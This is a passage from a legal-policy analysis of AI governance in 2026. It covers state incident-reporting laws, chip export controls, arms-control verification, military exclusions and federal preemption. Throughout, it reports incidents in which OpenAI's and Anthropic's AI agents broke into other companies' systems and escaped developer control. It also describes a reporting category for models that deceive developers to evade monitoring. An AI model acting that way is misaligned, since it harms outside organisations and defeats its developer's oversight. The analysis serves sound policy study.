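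President Trump revoked the executive order behind this work in January 2025, and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees the same month. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre where companies and agencies would share information about AI security threats. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several foreign partners issued guidance, also voluntary, on using AI in industrial control systems. The guidance advised operators to keep a way of running the plant without AI.

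In autumn 2026, developers began to adopt a separate, self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Congress had passed a general law in 2022 giving infrastructure operators 72 hours to report cyber incidents, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rules that would put it into effect. Binding duties written specifically for the most advanced AI models have come from the states.

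### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It borrows from emergency management by making AI developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, defined as those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

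A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

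The state sets no minimum for these frameworks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to promise little. Publication encourages companies to promise more, since journalists and competitors can see whose promises are weak.

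A developer must publish a report on each new model it releases, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. This duty covers models that product and consumer law largely miss because nobody has bought them.

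Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury,
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm,
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury,
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

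The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts incident reports from developers and the public.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties in court, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million, and 0.005% for one with revenues of $20 billion. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so, because the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

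SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. This is a partial check on companies that fail to report, but most other staff are not covered and must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

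### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that cost a company $900 million but hurt nobody would probably not meet the threshold either, whereas a European power company would have to give warning of a much smaller attack within a day.

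The attorney general began an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. The company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The state sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which allow a court to order changes that SB 53 does not provide for.

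By August, OpenAI wanted a stricter SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked for mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Monitoring during testing would have addressed the Hugging Face attack more directly than a shorter reporting deadline.

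In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The state's recommendations followed in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

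- baseline safety standards set by the state,
- independent testing during training, development and deployment,
- wider incident reporting,
- a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and
- a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

None of this is law yet. If the legislature adopted it, California would have the inspection and emergency powers that SB 53 left out when it borrowed the reporting duty.

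SB 53 was partly an attempt to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. It recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this recommendation, because SB 53 did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year.

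### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53, and signed the amendments in March 2026. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Each report must contain the same four items as in California: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

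| | NIS2 | DORA | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators in 18 sectors | Financial firms | AI developers above a computing threshold | Large AI developers |
| First report due | 24 hours after becoming aware | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after identifying the incident |
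| Recipient | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Financial supervisor | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important operators | Set by each member state | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

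The choice of regulator is the more interesting difference. The original bill required developers to give the state's homeland security and emergency division access to their unredacted safety protocols and to submit a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law puts a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. That department supervises companies continuously, while an emergency agency mostly acts when something has gone wrong.

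*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department also has broad power to write rules. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to copying SB 53 at the federal level partly because a federal version would be hard to update. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise a threshold fairly easily, but Congress might leave one untouched for a decade.

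Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer that operates in all three states may still have to decide several times whether and by when it must report the same event. SB 53 partly remedies this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead.

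### How well the regime fits AI

The regime's main advantage is early information. An authority that hears about a flaw on the first day can warn other operators before it affects them, whereas a damages suit may reveal the flaw two years later. Under SB 53, the state can also learn from the summaries on internal use about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

Every reporting deadline starts when the operator notices the incident. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, so a 24-hour deadline would not have produced a report any sooner. A power failure is obvious, but an AI agent can copy data from another company's server without leaving any sign that its developer is looking for. Inspection and compulsory monitoring therefore matter more for AI developers than for electricity companies, but SB 53 requires neither.

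None of these laws compensates victims. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets private individuals sue over a violation, according to the National Law Review and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 leaves victims' other legal rights intact, but it can make those rights harder to use because it exempts incident reports from California's public records law. For example, a company whose systems were damaged by an AI agent could not get the developer's report through a public records request.

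Some secrecy is necessary because a report describing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. That reason weakens once the developer fixes the problem, yet SB 53's exemption has no end date. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised summaries, but so few developers are above the threshold that the summaries may have to be very vague to avoid identifying them.

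The regime can also favour the companies it supervises. The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies such as OpenAI may already be able to afford stricter rules, while their competitors may not. SB 53 limits this effect by reserving most of its duties for companies with revenues above $500 million. The November proposals could remove that protection because they call for baseline standards for all AI companies. Designation may also entrench a company, because a government will find it hard to let a supplier fail after declaring it essential.

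Infrastructure law is also built around continued service, while the safest response to a dangerous AI model may be to switch it off. If hundreds of hospitals used the model to monitor patients, an emergency shutdown could cause deaths. Exit plans like those in DORA could help reconcile the two aims. The hospitals would have to show that they could care for their patients without the model, and the developer that it could stop the model. California's proposals cover the developer's part, but a shutdown order will be much easier to give if the hospitals have already practised working without the model.

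## Arms control and export control

Arms control is meant to restrain governments. Even if California could order a company to switch off a dangerous model, it could not order the Pentagon or the Chinese army to do so. Under arms control, states agree to ban or limit a weapon, declare what they hold, let outsiders check, and answer breaches with diplomatic pressure or sanctions. Export control is the domestic counterpart, in which a government decides what technology its companies may send abroad and to whom.

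### How a weapons treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans an entire class of weapon. Each member state declares its stocks and the factories that could make more. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the stocks being destroyed. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at short notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the best precedents for AI, because both back legal promises with technical inspection.

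Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The survivors had no claim under the convention, because states owe its duties only to each other.

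No inspection system catches every breach, so verification usually aims to detect those big enough to matter while there is still time to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form could be enough for a bomb, and it tries to detect the loss of that much within about a month.

### How an export licence works

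Suppose a Texas distributor receives an order for 1,000 advanced AI chips from a data centre in Malaysia. The distributor has to check whether the chips are on the government's control list, whether Malaysia is a destination that requires a licence, whether the buyer is on a list of restricted foreign companies, and what the buyer will do with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses the licence. Wilfully evading the rules is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

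BIS can change these rules quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it do so without consulting the public first. Congress also exempted most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, so a company has few ways to challenge a licence refusal.

A company on the restricted list may currently be able to order through a subsidiary that is not on it, although the other checks still apply. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the extension that November during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

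### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed these systems since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to continue work on the subject, but such resolutions are not binding.

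In September 2026, diplomats doubted that members of the autonomous weapons talks would agree on rules, because the United States and Russia opposed them (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The following month, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to set limits on AI in warfare (*AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*, 2026).

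The convention's 128 members met in Geneva in November. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The UN Secretary-General, the Pope and the Red Cross had all called for strong, legally binding rules.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. Most states had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still used the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised a binding result. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years and left its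 legal status undecided.

Løvold considers this a defeat and thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. A diplomat quoted by Geo News was a little more hopeful, since a binding protocol remains possible and the deadline is short. The word "elaborate" may also matter less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding one. But unlike the autonomous weapons talks, that committee had a mandate for a convention and could vote when consensus failed.

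States could also negotiate without the countries that object, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five European members that border Russia decided to leave it in 2025. If the main producers of autonomous weapons ignored a ban, it might still discourage some governments from buying them, but it would not restrain the armies most likely to use them.

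### American controls on chips and model weights

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has mostly tightened the rules since then, with some reversals. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. It also added model weights to the control list for the first time. Developers would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless anyone could download those weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

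The present rules date from 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The repeal covers the list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the United States now has no export control specifically for weights. A developer that sent unpublished weights to a company on the restricted list would probably still need a licence under the general rules.

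For chips, the controls are stricter than before:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company with its headquarters there, wherever the chips are going.
- They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
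- They need one for a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from the embargoed countries remote access to a significant amount of computing power.

The last rule closes a loophole that let a Chinese developer that could not buy chips rent them in Malaysia instead. Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

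"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that limit. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years for 10^26. The limit therefore looks low enough to stop a company from training a leading model at one site. It is less effective at stopping a company from running a finished model, which BIS also wants to prevent, because a few hundred chips can serve many users. A company might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, though slow links between them would make it difficult to train a single model.

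BIS controls exports of chips but no longer controls exports of the model weights trained on them, which is odd if the aim is to keep advanced capabilities from rivals. The policy is easier to defend on practical grounds, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but a thief can copy weights without going through customs, and developers already have commercial reasons to protect their weights.

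### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023 several academics, companies and states, along with the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and the IAEA checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the system has lasted more than five decades, but that enforcement is uneven and the five permanent members of the Security Council keep weapons they deny to others. An AI treaty would face the same complaint if the countries with the leading developers kept their lead while everyone else accepted limits.

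*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds to three common objections. The first is that governments disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and the paper replies that independent tests can show whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or hack a network. The second is that software is intangible, and the paper replies that developing such a model takes costly equipment and a great deal of energy. The third is that the IAEA has failed, and the paper replies that most assessments consider it successful. The reply about testing is only partly convincing, because much of the disagreement concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

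The paper also distinguishes two kinds of agency that people often confuse. One would inspect individual companies and data centres, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. The other would certify whole countries, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how governments supervise their airlines. Certification intrudes less on companies, but it depends on each government supervising its developers honestly. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), several proposals now combine features of different bodies, such as the IAEA, the UN's climate science panel and the European physics laboratory CERN.

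*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a complete draft treaty. It would prohibit large-scale training and require owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to move it to a monitored facility. Existing services such as ChatGPT could continue. Inspectors could limit how fast chips exchange data, because training a large model requires constant communication between chips, while running a finished one requires much less. If inspectors could not confirm that a facility was complying, the treaty's executive council could remotely disable the chips there.

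### Uranium, chips and weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments can therefore control. The comparison fits chips much better than model weights.

| | Uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Yes, chip by chip | No, since nobody knows how many copies exist |
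| How hard is it to make more? | Needs mining and enrichment plants | Needs factories that few companies can build | Copying a file costs almost nothing |
| Does civilian use look different? | Usually, because most reactor fuel is below 5% uranium-235 and weapons use about 90% | No, the same chip can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model | No, the same model can help a doctor or a hacker |
| How can inspectors find a hidden supply? | Radiation and traces of particles | Power use and cooling equipment, if the site is large | No physical trace |

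A model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive. If its developer publishes the weights, or someone steals and shares them, no agency can recover every copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to such a release. Nearly all treaty proposals therefore focus on chips.

AI also has no fixed quantity for inspectors to look for, like the IAEA's 25 kilograms. A treaty can set a limit in computing operations, but better training methods keep reducing the number of operations a given capability needs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" might copy the institution without having the knowledge that IAEA inspections depend on.

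### The case for verification through chips

AI chip production depends on a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and that three companies make the high-speed memory. An agency could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt chip production.

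Inside the data centre, cameras would show whether anyone added or removed chips, and meters would record power use and network traffic. Inspectors could repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remained, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be enough for declared sites, even if the treaty's limit falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. Inspectors also avoid having to test what a model can do, which is difficult, because they only need to know how the chips were used.

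Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring data centres. Under treaties signed in 1987 and 1991, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes similar monitoring at the entrances of data centres and rates it highly feasible within two years. Most data centres already have fences and cameras, so the main change would be sharing control of them.

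### The case against

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that inspectors could find undeclared chips. They cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to specific companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.

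Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. The draft treaty's limit is 16 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office. If a dangerous capability needs 100,000 chips today and better methods reduce that number by two thirds each year, then after a little over two years a developer could do the same work in a building that satellites might miss. After eight years, the work would need about 15 chips.

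In 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was regularly checking the country's declared nuclear material. States responded by giving the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Under an AI treaty, states could similarly hide chips from inspectors. Of the eight AI treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, but two have no measures for finding hidden chips.

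Supporters can answer that the hidden supply of chips would stop growing once an agency tracked every new one, and would then shrink as old chips wore out. This is a good argument for starting early, since each year of untracked sales adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

Limits on data exchange may also become less useful. Developers now do much of their training by having a model generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and generating answers looks much like ordinary use. Politics may be a greater obstacle than these technical problems, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that process their companies' secrets and perhaps their own intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten leave politics out of their analysis.

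Chip verification suits a treaty that limits very large training runs, provided states agree to the treaty before developers can get the same results with far fewer chips. It can do little about capabilities that have already spread.

### What the military exclusions remove

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. For example, a program that searches recorded video for a person's face is a high-risk system if a company sells it to the police, and all the Act's duties on data, testing and human oversight apply. None of those duties apply if the company sells the same program only to an army, which uses it to choose targets for drones.

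The EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A product safety test would also suit weapons badly, since weapons are designed to cause harm. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention does not fill the gap, because it leaves out national defence and lets states exempt national security activities. An AI system used in a weapon is therefore subject to fewer AI-specific rules than one used to screen job applicants.

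The word "exclusively" limits the AI Act's military exemption. If an army lends its AI program to the police to look for a burglar, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public also keeps its duties under the Act when a defence ministry buys the model.

"National security" is the easier label to abuse, because it can cover intelligence work, counter-terrorism and perhaps border surveillance as well as war. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a government that made telecoms companies hand over data could not escape EU law simply by invoking national security. The ruling may help less here, because the law it concerned lacked such a broad exclusion.

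American liability law has a similar exception. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. An AI developer that built a targeting system to the Pentagon's specifications could use this defence. A developer that sold the Pentagon its ordinary chatbot would find the defence harder to use, because the government would not have specified the design.

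### The law of armed conflict

Armies that use AI must obey the law of armed conflict, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their later protocols and customary rules that bind every state. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and do everything feasible to verify a target. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A 1977 protocol also requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they use it. The United States has not joined that protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

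Suppose a program identifies a building as a militia headquarters with 90% confidence. The officer in charge still has to consider what the estimate is based on, who else might be inside and whether there is time to look again. The law sets no minimum confidence level and no minimum time for making the decision.

It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for an honest mistake. In September 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan. He relied on aerial video and an informant who said only insurgents were present. The bombs killed dozens of civilians, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed no civilians were there, and German courts refused compensation to other victims' relatives. Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2021 that Germany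 had investigated the strike adequately.

The colonel could have used the same defence if a program had replaced the informant. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who sincerely trusts a mistaken program may not have committed one. This is why supporters of new rules want to require human control in advance. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC (2026), told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

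### Secrecy and racing

Treating AI as a security matter can encourage the behaviour that makes it dangerous. Maas says in *AI is Like…*, a survey of metaphors, that calling AI a strategic asset comparable to nuclear weapons draws attention to races between states. A government that believes it is in a race has reason to hide its progress and see safety testing as a delay. Maas also says the US military gained a larger role in cybersecurity by describing the internet as a domain of conflict.

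The November chip rule gives the critics some evidence. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. It took effect on the day of publication, with public comments to follow. It is meant to deny computing power to rivals and does not require American developers to make their own models safer.

Secrecy can also make a race look closer than it is. In 1960 American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the politicians had feared, but the United States had already decided to build more of its own.

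Defenders of arms control reply that only states can restrain states. Consumer lawsuits and insurance premiums cannot restrain the Chinese army or the Pentagon. If either government is building a dangerous system, an agreement between the two is the only legal means of stopping both, and security officials will have to negotiate it. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and inspected each other's factories while they were still enemies.

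That example supports arms control much better than it supports export control. Inspections can show each side that it is not falling behind, whereas export controls are meant to keep one side behind. Export controls could still help bring about a treaty if the United States offered China access to chips in return for inspections, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology. China would have less reason to accept once it could make enough advanced chips of its own.

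## When several bodies of law claim the same harm

Arms control binds states, so it seldom overlaps with a consumer lawsuit. The other bodies of law often apply to the same company over the same event, and the victim, the regulators and the prosecutor don't have to agree on which one to use. One proceeding can then help or obstruct another.

### Broken safety rules as evidence of carelessness

In most American states, negligence is much easier to prove if the defendant broke a safety statute meant to prevent that kind of accident. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that a man who drove his buggy after dark without lights was negligent for that reason alone. California courts presume carelessness in such cases unless the defendant rebuts the presumption, much as courts applying the EU's new liability rules will presume that a product was defective.

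A victim might use California's SB 53 in this way, because it requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promised to monitor every test but didn't, and someone got hurt, the victim could ask the court to presume the developer was careless. The developer would answer that SB 53 gives individuals no right to sue. The outcome is hard to predict, partly because the rule the developer broke is one it wrote itself, in its own framework.

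Following an industry's usual standards helps a defendant less than breaking them hurts it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tugs had no radio, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). By the same reasoning as in *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could find every lab careless if they all monitored their agents too little.

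### Evidence that passes between courts and regulators

By 1996 some lawyers suing over Firestone tyres knew of a pattern of crashes in which the tread had come off. They did not tell NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, partly because they feared their cases would suffer if an investigation found no defect. Firestone recalled the tyres only in August 2000. Congress then required manufacturers to report regularly to NHTSA on the injury claims they receive.

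One company's disclosure can also prompt another to look for the same problem. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own test records. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reports that Anthropic found its models had entered the production systems of three organisations, two of which had noticed nothing.

Fear of liability can discourage this kind of openness. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a model's safeguards before they make it, because a company can use a careful risk analysis to defend itself against a charge of recklessness. But the document will also show a court which dangers the company knew about. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore write less down, which leaves regulators with less information.

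Duties sometimes conflict directly. In May 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises to users, and the judge ended the general preservation duty that autumn. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reports that 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve its evidence about the Hugging Face attack. Those records might include Europeans' personal data, but the GDPR lets a company keep data that it needs for legal claims, so OpenAI could probably preserve the records without violating the GDPR.

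Duplication is more common than outright conflict. Alabama, California and Delaware each subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*; Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*; Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Delaware has a further reason to investigate because it had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.

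### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, as it did for the injured patients who could not sue over medical devices. It requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The ban would have exempted criminal penalties and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The California Attorney General opposed it, arguing that AI changes so quickly that the country needs states to be able to respond. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

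On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a bill to preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and the states' own purchase and use of AI.

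In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating the development of AI and from penalising a developer for a crime that someone else committed with its model. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children, and could still decide where data centres may be built. Such a law would probably override SB 53, which regulates development. Florida could still pursue its claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT dishonestly, but it might not be able to penalise OpenAI over the university shooting.

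A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn published the same month was narrower. It would have preempted state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models and most state laws on digital copies of people's voices and faces, but left general law, including negligence law, in place. Bills that are not mainly about AI can also preempt state law. In June 2026 California led a coalition against a federal privacy bill that would have preempted stronger state privacy laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* (2026). Montana relies on its own privacy law in its suit against OpenAI.

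The main court challenge concerned Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which Trump's order had criticised by name. In April 2026 xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. They relied on constitutional rights such as free speech and equal protection because there was no federal AI statute to displace the state law. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before the court ruled on the original's validity.

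The order has therefore had more effect on state legislators than on the law. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the main AI-specific federal statute in August 2026 was still the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

After the Hugging Face attack, Congress turned to debating new federal duties. In September senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for victims to sue developers,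 and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A federal duty could add to the states' rules or replace them, depending on whether Congress attached a preemption clause.

### The Hugging Face attack under six bodies of law

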